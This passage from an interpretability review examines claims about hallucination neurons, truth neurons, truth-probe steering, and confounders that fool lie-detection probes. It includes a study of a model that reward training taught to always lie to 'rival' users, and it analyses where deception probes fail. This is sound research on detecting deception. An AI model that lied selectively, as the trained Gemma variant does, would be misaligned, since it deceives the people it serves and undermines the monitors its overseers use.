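Gao and colleagues tested for a causal effect by multiplying the activations of the H-neurons by factors from 0, which removes them, to 3. They then measured how often the models accepted a false premise in a question, followed misleading information in a supplied text, abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, and complied with a harmful request. These rates generally rose with the factor, by an average of about 3.0 percentage points per unit in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones, though some rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues conclude that H-neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety, and that hallucination is one form of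 it.

The paper does not report how scaling the neurons affected factual accuracy on TriviaQA, the task used to select them. A model can become more willing to accept a false premise without making more mistakes on ordinary questions. In the test with misleading text, the task is to answer from the text supplied, so the compliance rate is the benchmark's own accuracy score. A higher rate could mean that the model follows instructions better.

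Gao and colleagues also don't report scaling random neurons for comparison. Without that control, we can't tell how much of the change is specific to H-neurons. The evidence supports the claim that H-neurons affect compliance in several settings, but not the claim that they cause factual errors.

### Effects on factual accuracy

Vaddi and Vaddi tested factual errors more directly. In three models, they scaled the neurons that predicted hallucination in each domain and counted wrong answers to 200 new questions per domain. Zeroing the neurons raised the hallucination rate by 0.0019 (p = 0.316), or roughly seven answers in 3,600. Tripling their activations lowered it by 0.0006. Scaling random neurons had almost no effect either.

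Vankadaru and colleagues compared interventions on selected and random neurons in 16 combinations of model and dataset, and found no significant difference in any of them. On average, selected neurons changed the output by 0.0042 more than random ones did, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0002 to 0.0096. Some combinations had fewer than 50 hallucinated answers to test on, but those with more statistical power showed no advantage for selected neurons either.

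Cavus and colleagues do report a causal effect, but their figures offer little support for the idea that H-neurons cause hallucination. They give the models' accuracy on 500 questions, averaged over five runs:

| Model and dataset | H-neurons zeroed | No change | H-neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 47.2% | 49.6% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 47.7% | 48.6% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

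If the neurons caused hallucination, removing them should make answers more accurate. In Gemma, accuracy instead fell by 2.4 percentage points. Intervening on random neurons lowered it by 1.4 points, so only 1 point, or five questions in 500, is specific to the H-neurons. The reported significance test (p < 0.001) compares suppression with the unchanged model, not with the random control. In MedGemma, intervening on random neurons changed accuracy by 1.8 points, twice as much as zeroing the H-neurons did, and in the opposite direction. Doubling the H-neurons also lowered accuracy in both models, so the results look more like mild disruption than a way to raise or lower hallucination. Cavus and colleagues did not test the models' general abilities and acknowledge that general damage could explain the effect.

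One study did make answers more accurate. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-32B to produce academic references from memory and looked for neurons that predict errors in each field of a reference, such as title or authors. To deal with correlated neurons, they used an elastic net, which combines the L1 and L2 penalties, and kept only neurons selected in more than 60% of 20 resampled fits. This left 30 to 224 neurons per field.

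| Field | No change | That field's neurons zeroed | Random neurons zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 82.8% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% |
| Year | 48.5% | 46.5% | 40.8% |
| Venue | 41.2% | 35.1% | 35.2% |
| DOI | 54.6% | 55.2% | 49.1% |

The gains for titles and authors are the best evidence so far that suppressing such neurons reduces factual errors, but they are weak evidence because each condition covered only about 100 references, so a gain of 6 percentage points is about six references. Suppression lowered accuracy for years and venues. Zeroing the year neurons improved author accuracy almost as much as zeroing the author neurons did (23.2% against 23.7%), so the effects are not clearly specific to a field. The random control is also puzzling, because removing at most a few hundred of 1.77 million neurons lowered title accuracy by 16 points. The comparison between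 targeted and random suppression narrowly missed significance (p = 0.062).

Making the neurons four times as active lowered accuracy in all five fields, which Chen and colleagues consider their clearest causal evidence. But amplifying the title neurons also reduced author accuracy from 17.5% to 0% and DOI accuracy from 54.6% to 2.4%. That suggests broad damage, and the researchers did not amplify random neurons for comparison.

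### Truth neurons

A different approach is to choose neurons by their effect on the answer. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Neurons*, gave six models TruthfulQA questions with one correct and one incorrect option, labelled A and B in random order. They estimated each neuron's effect on the probability of each letter using integrated gradients:

attribution = (a − a₀) × (average gradient of the probability between a₀ and a),

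where a is the neuron's activation and a₀ is its value on a baseline input. Attribution patching, which uses the gradient at a single point, can miss a neuron that raises the output by 1 only as its activation goes from 1 to 2. Averaging along the path from 0 to 3 gives a gradient of 1/3, and multiplying by 3 recovers the full effect.

The researchers subtracted each neuron's attribution for the incorrect letter from its attribution for the correct one. Using only questions that the model answered correctly, they kept neurons with large attributions on at least 40% of them. They then tested on a separate half of the data whether the average difference was above zero. Depending on the model, 35 to 655 "truth neurons" passed. Zeroing them changed accuracy as follows, in percentage points:

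| Model | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −7.1 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −5.7 | −3.4 | −7.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | −1.4 | −0.6 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −18.8 | −7.7 | −7.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | −8.0 | −11.3 | −0.5 |
| OLMo-2-13B | −12.5 | −9.2 | −3.0 |

Zeroing random neurons changed TruthfulQA accuracy by less than 1 point in every model, so the truth neurons do affect the answers. The size of the effect is harder to judge because Li, Cao and colleagues adjusted one selection threshold by hand for each model until suppression noticeably changed performance without destroying the model's ability to follow instructions. They did no equivalent tuning for the random neurons.

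They interpret the losses on TriviaQA and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, as evidence that the neurons encode truthfulness in general. Damage to general ability would produce the same losses, and neither test had a random control. In OLMo-2-7B, suppression lowered MMLU accuracy from 50.8% to 28.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but barely affected TruthfulQA accuracy. That model had scored only 50.8% on TruthfulQA before suppression, about the same as guessing between the two options. The Mistral-Nemo results are better evidence, because that model lost accuracy on both TruthfulQA and TriviaQA but almost none on MMLU.

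All three tests also require the model to choose a letter. A neuron that helps the model convert its chosen answer into "A" or "B" would raise the probability of the correct letter and be selected, even if it played no part in judging what is true. Asking the same questions without lettered options would help separate these roles.

### How far the measures explain the disagreement

The studies support different claims, and a result for one does not carry over to the others.

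| Study | Prediction | Causal effect | Unique location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | yes, with one failure | on compliance, without a random control | not tested |
| Derogar Odolou and colleagues | yes | not tested | evidence against |
| Vankadaru and colleagues | yes, perhaps largely by question set | none detected | evidence against |
| Vaddi and Vaddi | yes, mostly within a domain | none detected on errors | unstable selection |
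| Cavus and colleagues | yes | about 1 point beyond random in one model | evidence against |
| Chen and colleagues | yes | tentative, for two fields of five | stable selection, but uniqueness not tested |
| Li, Cao and colleagues | not tested | yes, on multiple-choice answers | not tested |

Differences in measurement could explain much of the conflict over H-neurons. If these neurons make a model more likely to attempt an answer when it could decline, scaling them up would increase compliance, as Gao and colleagues found. It would hardly change the results in most of Vaddi and Vaddi's domains, because there the model has to choose from a few fixed answers.

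The same hypothesis could account for the fall in accuracy that Cavus and colleagues observed, because they counted refusals as incorrect. An accuracy of 49.6% on 500 questions means 248 correct answers. Suppose the other 252 answers are false, and suppression turns 12 correct and 30 false answers into refusals. Accuracy would then fall to 47.2%, as it did in Gemma, but false answers would also fall, from 252 to 222. Counting correct answers, false answers and refusals separately would show whether this happens.

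That explanation is untested, and it depends on a compliance effect that has not yet been compared with a random control. It also doesn't explain why Chen and colleagues found gains when other experiments had null results, since all of these experiments measured whether answers were correct. Chen and colleagues used a larger model, a more stable selection method and a task that requires free recall, any of which might explain the difference. With about 100 references per condition, the gains could also be partly due to chance.

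## Does the model use the directions that truth probes find?

A probe direction draws on the whole activation vector, so it can pick up a signal that no single head or neuron carries strongly. Whether the model uses that signal seems to depend on what the probe was trained to predict. Shifting activations along a direction for statement truth can reverse whether a model labels simple statements true or false, but steering along a direction for answer correctness has had little or no effect.

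### Shifting verdicts on simple statements

Marks and Tegmark first used activation patching to find where LLaMA-2 models might store the truth of a statement. One prompt gave two labelled examples and ended with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". A second prompt replaced "Chicago" with "Toronto", which made the statement true. They copied the residual stream from the true version into the false one, one token position and layer at a time, and measured how far the model's output shifted from "FALSE" towards "TRUE".

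Three groups of activations had large effects. One probably encoded the city, and another already contained the answer word. The third was at the last word of the statement and its full stop. Marks and Tegmark hypothesized that the model stores a judgment of the whole statement there, and they targeted these activations in their later interventions.

They computed truth directions from statements on one subject and tested them on another. For example, they took a direction from statements about cities and added it to the activations for false translations, such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'". They also subtracted it from the activations for true translations. If D is the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), the effect on false statements is

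effect = (D(shifted false) − D(false)) / (D(true) − D(false)).

The effect is normalised, like recovery in activation patching. An effect of 0 means no change, and an effect of 1 means that the model labels false statements as true with the same confidence as it does true ones. Each cell in the table gives the effect of the logistic-regression direction, then that of the difference-in-means direction.

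| Source of the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 / 0.77 | 0.19 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.58 | 0.99 / 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.33 / 0.85 | 0.52 / 0.97 | 0.61 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 0.95 |
| "x is larger than y" | 0.28 / 0.71 | 0.27 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.67 | 0.96 / 1.01 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" | 0.07 / 0.26 | 0.13 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.66 | 1.02 / 1.03 |
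| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 / 0.70 | 0.08 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.68 | 0.46 / 0.27 |

The probes classified the translations about equally well, but in the 13-billion-parameter model the difference in means had far more effect. In the 70-billion-parameter model this advantage was smaller, and it disappeared for turning true into false. Training probes on both "larger" and "smaller" statements, rather than on "larger" alone, made them more accurate on translations, but their directions had less effect in the 13-billion-parameter model. Marks and Tegmark had no explanation for this.

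These results show that a direction learned from statements about cities can control verdicts about Spanish words, so it isn't specific to geography. They are weaker evidence that the direction represents truth. The difference in means between likely and unlikely text, which uses no truth labels, had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 in the 13-billion-parameter model. Truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95 in the translation statements, so this test barely separates them. Negated translations, where the correlation is −0.89, would be a better test.

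### Why the difference in means has more effect

The earlier example of truth and sentence length shows why. Truth changed only the first of two numbers, and sentence length changed both. As a result, the difference in means was (2, 0), while the best classifier's direction was (1, −1).

More generally, suppose that true and false activations scatter in the same way around their averages. With enough data, logistic regression then finds the direction

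w = Σ⁻¹(μ(true) − μ(false)),

up to its length, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the scatter. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ turns the direction away from axes along which the activations vary a lot for other reasons. This makes truth easier to read, but it also means that w no longer points the way the activations move when truth changes. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the direction for reading a concept a filter, and the direction in which the concept moves the activations a pattern.

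Marks and Tegmark scaled each shift so that, once it was added, its own probe would score the average false statement the same as the average true one. In the example, the shifts are (2, 0) and (1, −1), and both raise the classifier's score by 2. If later layers use the classifier's direction for truth, the two shifts should have the same effect. If later layers use only the first number, (1, −1) should have half the effect of (2, 0), and it also makes the sentence look shorter. The gap between the two shifts' effects in the 13-billion-parameter model therefore suggests that its later layers, if they respond roughly linearly, do not use the logistic-regression direction for truth.

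The shifts also differ in length (2 against about 1.4), which may explain part of the gap. A longer shift along (1, −1) would change the first number by the full 2, but it would disturb sentence length even more.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested a family of directions in three models. In all six main comparisons, the direction that steered a concept best was closer to the difference in means than the direction that predicted it best. A wider search across layers found the same for truthfulness and sentiment in 59 of 60 combinations. The best steering direction was sometimes the difference in means itself and sometimes a direction between it and the probe, depending on the concept and the layer.

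The same geometry helps explain the birth-year experiment by Emneby and colleagues, in which only a probe with a penalty found a direction that the model used. For a least-squares probe with two classes, a penalty λ changes the direction to (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ(true) − μ(false)), where I is the identity matrix. As λ grows, the direction turns towards the difference in means.

The choice between the classifier's direction and the difference in means matters little when the two nearly coincide. For honesty, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports an average cosine similarity between them of 0.94 in a Llama model and 0.80 in a Qwen model, where 1 means the same direction. The classes overlapped more in Qwen, so the classifier could improve its separation of them more by using a direction other than the difference in means.

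### Splitting a probe direction into features

Only some of the features that make up a truth direction may affect the model's answers, so Tiwari and colleagues split one into SAE features. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open Google model, true and false statements, told it to respond incorrectly, and measured t, the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False". They found the direction with a regression that separates truth from the presence of a negation. At layer 20, the direction distinguished true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

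If w is the probe direction, the probe's reading of an activation h is approximately

w · h ≈ Σ fᵢ(w · dᵢ),

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is how active the feature is. Tiwari and colleagues ranked the SAE's 16,384 features by alignment with the probe, |w · dᵢ|. They also ranked them by the average size of the gradient of t with respect to fᵢ, which estimates how sensitive the model's answer is to the feature. The top 100 of each list had 12 features in common. Chance would give 0.61, so the overlap is real but small.

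They then removed features by subtracting fᵢdᵢ from the activation. Removing features near the top of both lists flipped 13% of answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and random ones flipped 1%. The model still replied "True" or "False" every time. A further comparison used five random samples and sets of 16 features:

| Removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
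|---|---|---|
| Features that contribute most to the probe's reading | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Features high on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Features with the largest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features on both lists have a built-in advantage because the gradient ranking already uses their effect on the output. The weak effect of the probe-only features is more informative. They shift the probe's reading, as their selection guarantees, but usually don't change the answer. The difference was smaller on held-out data, where the shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and the probe-only features flipped 8.5%.

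To choose the features in the top row of the table, Tiwari and colleagues trained a sparse set of weights to reproduce the probe's reading from both alignment and activation, without using the model's answers. Suppose one feature has an alignment of 0.9 and an activation of 0.1, while another has an alignment of 0.3 and an activation of 5. The first adds 0.09 to the reading and the second adds 1.5, so ranking by alignment alone would pick the one that contributes less.

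Choosing features by contribution raised the flip rate from 6.1% to 17.6%. Removing the entire probe direction flipped 18.1%, so removing just 16 features had almost the same effect. In this case, selection by correlation found features that the model uses, as long as it took account of how active they were. The gradient ranking has a similar flaw, because it can rank an inactive feature highly even though removing that feature has no effect.

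It isn't clear that the features represent truth. In a test on 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. The model had answered "True" 710 times, so more of those answers could change, but the rates also differ (12.1% against 4.4%). Accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%, so about 74 of the 90 changes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Features that merely make the model more likely to answer "True" could produce the same pattern. A better test is whether removing them narrows the gap in t between true and false statements.

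The method also depends on the SAE preserving the probe's signal. Tiwari and colleagues tried it on a probe for cheating in Qwen3-8B's code, and the SAE's reconstruction kept only 26% of the probe's margin. Removing 50 selected features changed 32.7% of the probe's predictions on the reconstruction but only 2.1% on the real activations. When an SAE loses this much of the signal, a null result from its features would be weak evidence about the probe direction.

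### Steering towards correct answers

A model's verdicts on ready-made statements are easier to change than the facts in its own answers. However, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, report that steering changed the error rate in answers to TruthfulQA questions. They fitted a direction to correct and incorrect answers for 200 questions, then steered along it while the model answered the other 617. The table shows how many percentage points lower the error rate was with the strongest push towards "correct" than with the strongest push towards "incorrect".

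| Model | Correctness direction | Random direction | Perpendicular direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 9.1 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 9.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.0 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3 | −1.9 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.4 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.8 | −3.1 | −4.5 |

The correctness direction beat both controls in all six models, which is good evidence of a real effect. But these figures measure the change from one extreme of steering to the other. In Qwen2-7B, the error rate was 56% without steering, 61% at one extreme and 52% at the other, so steering reduced errors by 4 points compared with the unsteered model. If the runs at the two extremes were independent, chance alone would produce a gap of up to about 5.5 points 95% of the time with 617 questions. Only three of the models had larger gaps, although comparing the runs question by question would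 probably be a more sensitive test.

Cho and colleagues also projected out the correctness direction, which reduced detection to chance, and they describe the direction as necessary. They measured the effect on the detector's AUROC, not on the accuracy of the model's answers, so the result shows that the direction is necessary for detection but not that the model needs it to answer correctly.

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found no such effect in Qwen3-1.7B for a direction that separated questions the model went on to answer correctly from those it got wrong or declined. Pushing the model towards "correct" at the highest strength corrected 17% of 30 wrong answers, but pushing it equally hard the other way also corrected 17%. Of 30 correct answers, 80–83% stayed correct under either push. Most of the changes came from five questions that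 the model was apparently already close to answering correctly.

The two experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Cho and colleagues | Kazei |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | common misconceptions | factual recall |
| Label | correctness of a supplied answer | correctness of the answer to come |
| Position | every token | last token of the prompt, once |
| Largest dose | 25% of the average activation's length | 3,000 in raw units |
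| Scoring | word overlap with reference answers | a language model's judgment |
| Test questions | 617 | 60 |

A raw dose of 3,000 is about 1.8 times the length of a typical activation at the model's last layer. Kazei applied it at layer 18, where a push that large can disrupt computation in the remaining layers. The effect of a single push may also fade as the model writes, whereas Cho and colleagues applied theirs at every token. Their scoring can penalize an answer that mentions a misconception in order to reject it, because that answer may share more words with the wrong reference answers than with the right ones.

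Sample size alone could explain the disagreement. When the error rate falls from 56% to 52%, a net 7% or so of wrong answers become right, which is about two in 30. Kazei's experiment could not reliably detect so small a change, so its null result rules out a large effect but not one of the size that Cho and colleagues found.

Kazei's correctness direction may also have had little to do with the model's knowledge. The probe predicted correctness with 82.4% accuracy, but a classifier that used only features of the question, including its expected difficulty, reached 80.0%. Much of the probe's accuracy may therefore have come from detecting how hard the question was, and pushing an activation towards "easy question" would not give the model new facts.

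The same study clearly succeeded in steering refusal. The probe separated refusals from wrong answers with 89.4% accuracy, compared with 82.0% from the question alone. For 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly, Kazei pushed the activation along the probe's direction at the last layer. When the push was 0.9 times the activation's length, 97% of the answers began with typical refusal words such as "As of", up from 10%. With random directions, the share was at most 40%. Pushing refusals the opposite way turned most of them into attempted answers, nearly all wrong.

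But only 30% of the pushed answers became complete refusals. The others began like a refusal and then answered anyway. When Kazei forced the word "As" at the start without changing the activations, 37% became refusals. The direction therefore seems to control the opening words, and normal text generation produces the rest of the answer. Kazei's explanation for the contrast with correctness is that a model can always refuse, but needs a particular fact to answer correctly. Steering may work better on TruthfulQA because models often have both the misconception and the truth available.

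Accuracy again failed to predict a direction's effect. Kazei fitted another refusal probe to activations taken just before the model's final rescaling step. It was 88.9% accurate, almost the same as the original, but at the same dose it changed the opening words in 41% of cases, compared with the original's 92%. A direction trained to produce the opening words needed less than a quarter of the original probe's dose to change them in nearly all cases.

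Other attempts to steer correctness have mostly failed. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a study of models that apply the same layers repeatedly, tested seven ways of choosing a direction or training an intervention, and none consistently improved success on new questions. One adapter earned more reward during training but did no better than a random direction on 12 new tasks, though tests this small could miss modest gains.

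*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a null result with far more data. It studied models whose truthfulness depends on whether the user is an "ally" or a "rival", and a probe could read the truth from their activations perfectly. One model had learned never to answer rivals truthfully, and steering it along the probe direction produced no truthful answers to rivals in 1,000 trials at every dose tested. But a model trained this firmly may need a large change in its margin before any answer flips, so a partial effect would show up in the margin but not in the number of truthful answers.

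### Confidence and accuracy depend on the same parts

Researchers can also intervene elsewhere in the model, rather than steering along a probe direction, and observe both the probe's output and the model's answer. Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *SCIURus* on eight models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, using a probe that predicts whether a model knows the answer to a question. They had the model answer each question 32 times and trained the probe to predict the proportion of correct answers from the last layer's activations.

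Their patching experiment began by replacing the token vectors for the subject of a question, such as "Google Street View", with zeros. They then restored one internal activation at a time from the intact run and recorded the probability m of the correct answer and the probe's confidence p. If the same parts of the model support both, each restoration should recover the same fraction of each:

(m(restored) − m(corrupted)) / (m(clean) − m(corrupted)) = (p(restored) − p(corrupted)) / (p(clean) − p(corrupted)).

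Suppose corruption lowers the probe's confidence from 0.9 to 0.3 and the answer's probability from 0.8 to 0. If restoring an activation brings the confidence halfway back, to 0.6, the formula predicts that the answer's probability also returns halfway, to 0.4. In most cases, the formula explained more than 60% of the variation in m across 100 questions per model.

Teplica and colleagues also zeroed whole attention and MLP layers on five sets of questions. Layers that mattered for accuracy tended to matter for the probe too. The relationship was stronger than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, though it typically explained only about a third of the variation in accuracy.

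This is causal evidence that confidence and accuracy depend on many of the same parts of the model, but not that the model uses the probe direction to produce its answer. In the toy model from earlier, the truth of a statement determines both u, which the model uses, and v, which it doesn't. Damaging the part that computes the truth would disrupt both, even though v has no effect on the answer. Some of the overlap is unsurprising, because a model that cannot identify what a question is about can neither answer it nor estimate whether it can answer correctly. Zeroing an early or late MLP layer can also damage the model's language in general, which would both lower accuracy and disturb the probe.

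The exceptions show that the probe's confidence and the model's answer depend partly on different information. When the answer appeared in the question, as in "What is the owner of Google Street View?", restoring the token "Google" raised the probe's confidence but made the correct answer less likely. Attention heads in different layers also often carried the two kinds of information to the end of the prompt.

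### More than one truth direction

All the experiments so far assume a single direction, but several different ones may change a model's verdict. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, searched for sets of up to five perpendicular directions, v₁ to v₅, such that every mixture

λ₁v₁ + … + λ₅v₅, with no λ below zero,

also controls the verdict. These mixtures form a cone. The search trained the directions so that adding them made the model answer "Yes" to false statements, and ablating them made it answer "No" to true ones. It also penalised changes to the model's responses to unrelated instructions.

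The researchers tested random mixtures from each cone and measured how often ablation turned a truthful answer into an untruthful one:

| Model | 1 direction | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 91.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6% | 45.1% | 67.2% | 78.9% | 65.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 97.3% |
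| Gemma-2-2B | 100% | 100% | 53.7% | 43.1% | 27.1% |

A single direction, labeled the difference in means in the paper's table, flipped almost every answer. In the three larger models, cones of five directions worked nearly as well. Many directions can therefore control an answer, so successfully steering with a probe direction doesn't show that it is the only truth direction.

Yu and colleagues suggest that the extra directions may capture different aspects of factual reasoning, such as certainty. Part of their evidence is that only v₁ had any similarity to the difference in means, with cosines of about 0.12 to 0.23 in Gemma-2-9B, while the cosines for the other directions were below 10⁻⁸. Two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine near 0.02, so the near-zero values probably result from how the search builds its directions rather than from a property of the model.

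Several perpendicular directions can also affect the same signal. Suppose the model becomes more likely to answer "Yes" as its activation moves along (1, 1)/√2. Adding either (1, 0) or (0, 1), which are perpendicular to each other, moves the activation about 0.71 along that direction.

The ablation results are harder to explain as one signal spread over several directions. If the signal were spread evenly over five directions, ablating any one of them would leave four fifths of it. The high flip rates may therefore reflect several separate signals. They may also result from the problem with projecting out a direction whose average activation is far from zero, which Yu and colleagues did at every layer and token.

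A direction that favours "Yes" would also meet both training goals, since adding it produces "Yes" and removing it produces "No". The researchers tried other answer words, such as "true" and "false", and found little difference, so the directions are probably not tied to one word, but they could still represent agreement instead of truth. Asking the model whether each statement is false would help to separate the two, because the correct answer for a true statement would then be "No".

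## What do selected components track when they do not track truth?

A component that tracks agreement looks like a truth detector when "Yes" is usually the right answer. The table lists other properties that can be mistaken for truth in selection data, with examples that distinguish each property from truth.

| What the component tracks | Why it goes with truth in selection data | Examples that separate them |
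|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | models usually give true statements a higher probability | a context that makes the false answer more likely |
| Persona belief | the model answers as its default self, whose beliefs are mostly true | a role with false beliefs |
| Compliance | the true answer usually also does what the prompt asks | an instruction that only the false answer follows |
| The answer the task calls for | every task calls for the truth | tasks that call for a falsehood |
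| The model's judgement of its answer | models mostly endorse their correct answers | correct answers that the model rejects, wrong ones that it endorses |
| Topic, format or length | true and false examples happen to differ in it | pairs that match in everything except truth |

An AUROC near 0 on examples where truth conflicts with another property shows that the other property outweighs truth in the probe's score, but the score can still contain information about truth. Suppose the score is t + 2c, where t is +1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one, and c is +1 for an answer that obeys the prompt and −1 for one that doesn't. If only the true answers obey, they score 3 and the false ones score −3, so the AUROC is 1. If only the false answers obey, they score 1 and the true ones score −1, so the AUROC is 0. Yet among answers that all obey or all disobey, the probe still ranks every true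 answer above every false one.

### Likelihood, persona belief and compliance

Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight existing probes, one of them in two versions, on models playing people with false beliefs. They wrote system prompts for 15 personas, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, once truthfully as the default assistant and once falsely as one of the personas, for a total of 8,916 responses. One of the researchers checked by hand that the models had stayed in role.

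In the "on-policy" condition, each answer appears with the prompt that produced it. A probe could score perfectly by detecting the words "staunch flat-earther" in the prompt, because every answer under that prompt is false. The shared-prompt condition removes this cue by placing both answers under the persona prompt. The true answer is then out of character and usually the less likely of the two.

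Three further tests set truth against one property at a time:

- **Likelihood.** A quiz awards points for wrong answers. After 16 rounds, nearly all answered wrongly, the model gives the wrong answer to the next question a higher probability than the right one.
- **Persona belief.** The model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt says that the reply may agree or disagree with Nora, so the answer 42 contradicts the persona without breaking an instruction.
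- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer is "(13)" and the wrong one is "[11]". Other prompts ask for round brackets, so the type of bracket is not a cue by itself.

The table gives AUROCs for Llama, with truth defined by what the default assistant would say.

| What the probe learned to tell apart | On-policy | Shared prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
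|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements (Marks/Bürger truth probe) | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements as chat replies (Marks/Bürger lie probe) | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Characters who tell the truth or deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
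| Honest and deceptive answers, read from the reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict facts in the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| The researchers' own probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

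Compliance was the hardest test. Every existing probe scored below 0.4 except the last, whose 0.956 is no success because the same probe ranks answers backwards on persona belief. The Marks/Bürger lie probe fell from 0.899 on-policy to 0.105. Likelihood alone can't explain this, since the probe scored 1.000 when truth and likelihood conflicted. (Compliance is also what changed when Gao and colleagues scaled H-neurons.)

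Compliance explains the role-play failures less well. Under the shared prompt, the Marks/Bürger lie probe still scored 0.885, and the probe with the lowest compliance score, 0.032, did best of the existing probes. Obeying a rule about brackets may affect the activations differently from staying in character. The probe that scored 0.032 for compliance in Llama scored 0.989 on the same test in Gemma 3 and 0.355 in Gemma 4, so the training data alone don't determine what a probe tracks.

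The shared-prompt failures could also have come from inserting text that the model would not have written itself. In a check that put both answers under the default assistant's prompt, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.991, compared with 0.328 under the persona prompt, so inserted text alone does not make the probe fail.

### Training against the confounders

Von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe partly on examples in which the true answer disobeys the prompt. In one, the system prompt reads "No matter the question, always answer with No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both replies, with "Yes" labelled honest and "No" deceptive. The models assigned the obedient wrong answer more than 99% of the combined probability of the two replies, so the true answer was both disobedient and unlikely. These examples made up a third of the data,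 and the rest were plain and negated statements.

The researchers acknowledge that the perfect scores on the three tests were expected, because they had designed the training data to remove those confounders. The score of 0.976 on role-play is better evidence, since the training data contained no personas. The probe also scored 0.978 with both answers under the assistant's prompt, where truth and compliance agree again, so it had not simply learned to treat disobedient answers as true. It was weaker on some fictional worlds, scoring 0.693 for the British wizard in Gemma 3 under the shared prompt.

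One failure remains unexplained. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 1.000 on-policy and at least 0.990 on all three confounder tests, but 0.171 under the shared prompt. The researchers conclude that other confounders probably remain. One possibility is that a model playing a flat-earther treats "the Earth is round" as the lie when asked the follow-up question. The Nora test might miss this because its prompt describes only Nora's private belief about one sum, which may not make the model adopt her point of view.

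### The answer the task calls for

*The Truth Was Never Gone* examines a confounder that no amount of honest data can remove. In its game, the system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe that learns from ally trials receives identical labels whichever of the two it is meant to detect. The paper calls this perfect aliasing. With rivals the two labels are opposites, which means that

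AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1 − AUROC(truth).

Reward training had taught one version of Gemma-2-9B to lie to rivals every time. At its final layer, a truth probe trained on ally trials scored 0.006 on rival trials. By the formula, the same probe scored 0.994 as a detector of the prescribed answer. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 for truth on the same activations, so the model had neither hidden the truth nor stopped representing it.

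The mixed probe cannot have relied only on the prescribed answer and the user's role. Let p be the prescribed answer, with the two bit values coded as +1 and −1, and let r be the role, with +1 for an ally and −1 for a rival. The truth is then p × r. A linear probe on p and r computes ap + br + c. To match the truth, this must be positive when p and r are both +1 and when both are −1, and adding those two conditions gives c > 0. It must also be negative in the two cases where p and r differ, and adding those conditions gives c < 0, so no choice of weights works.

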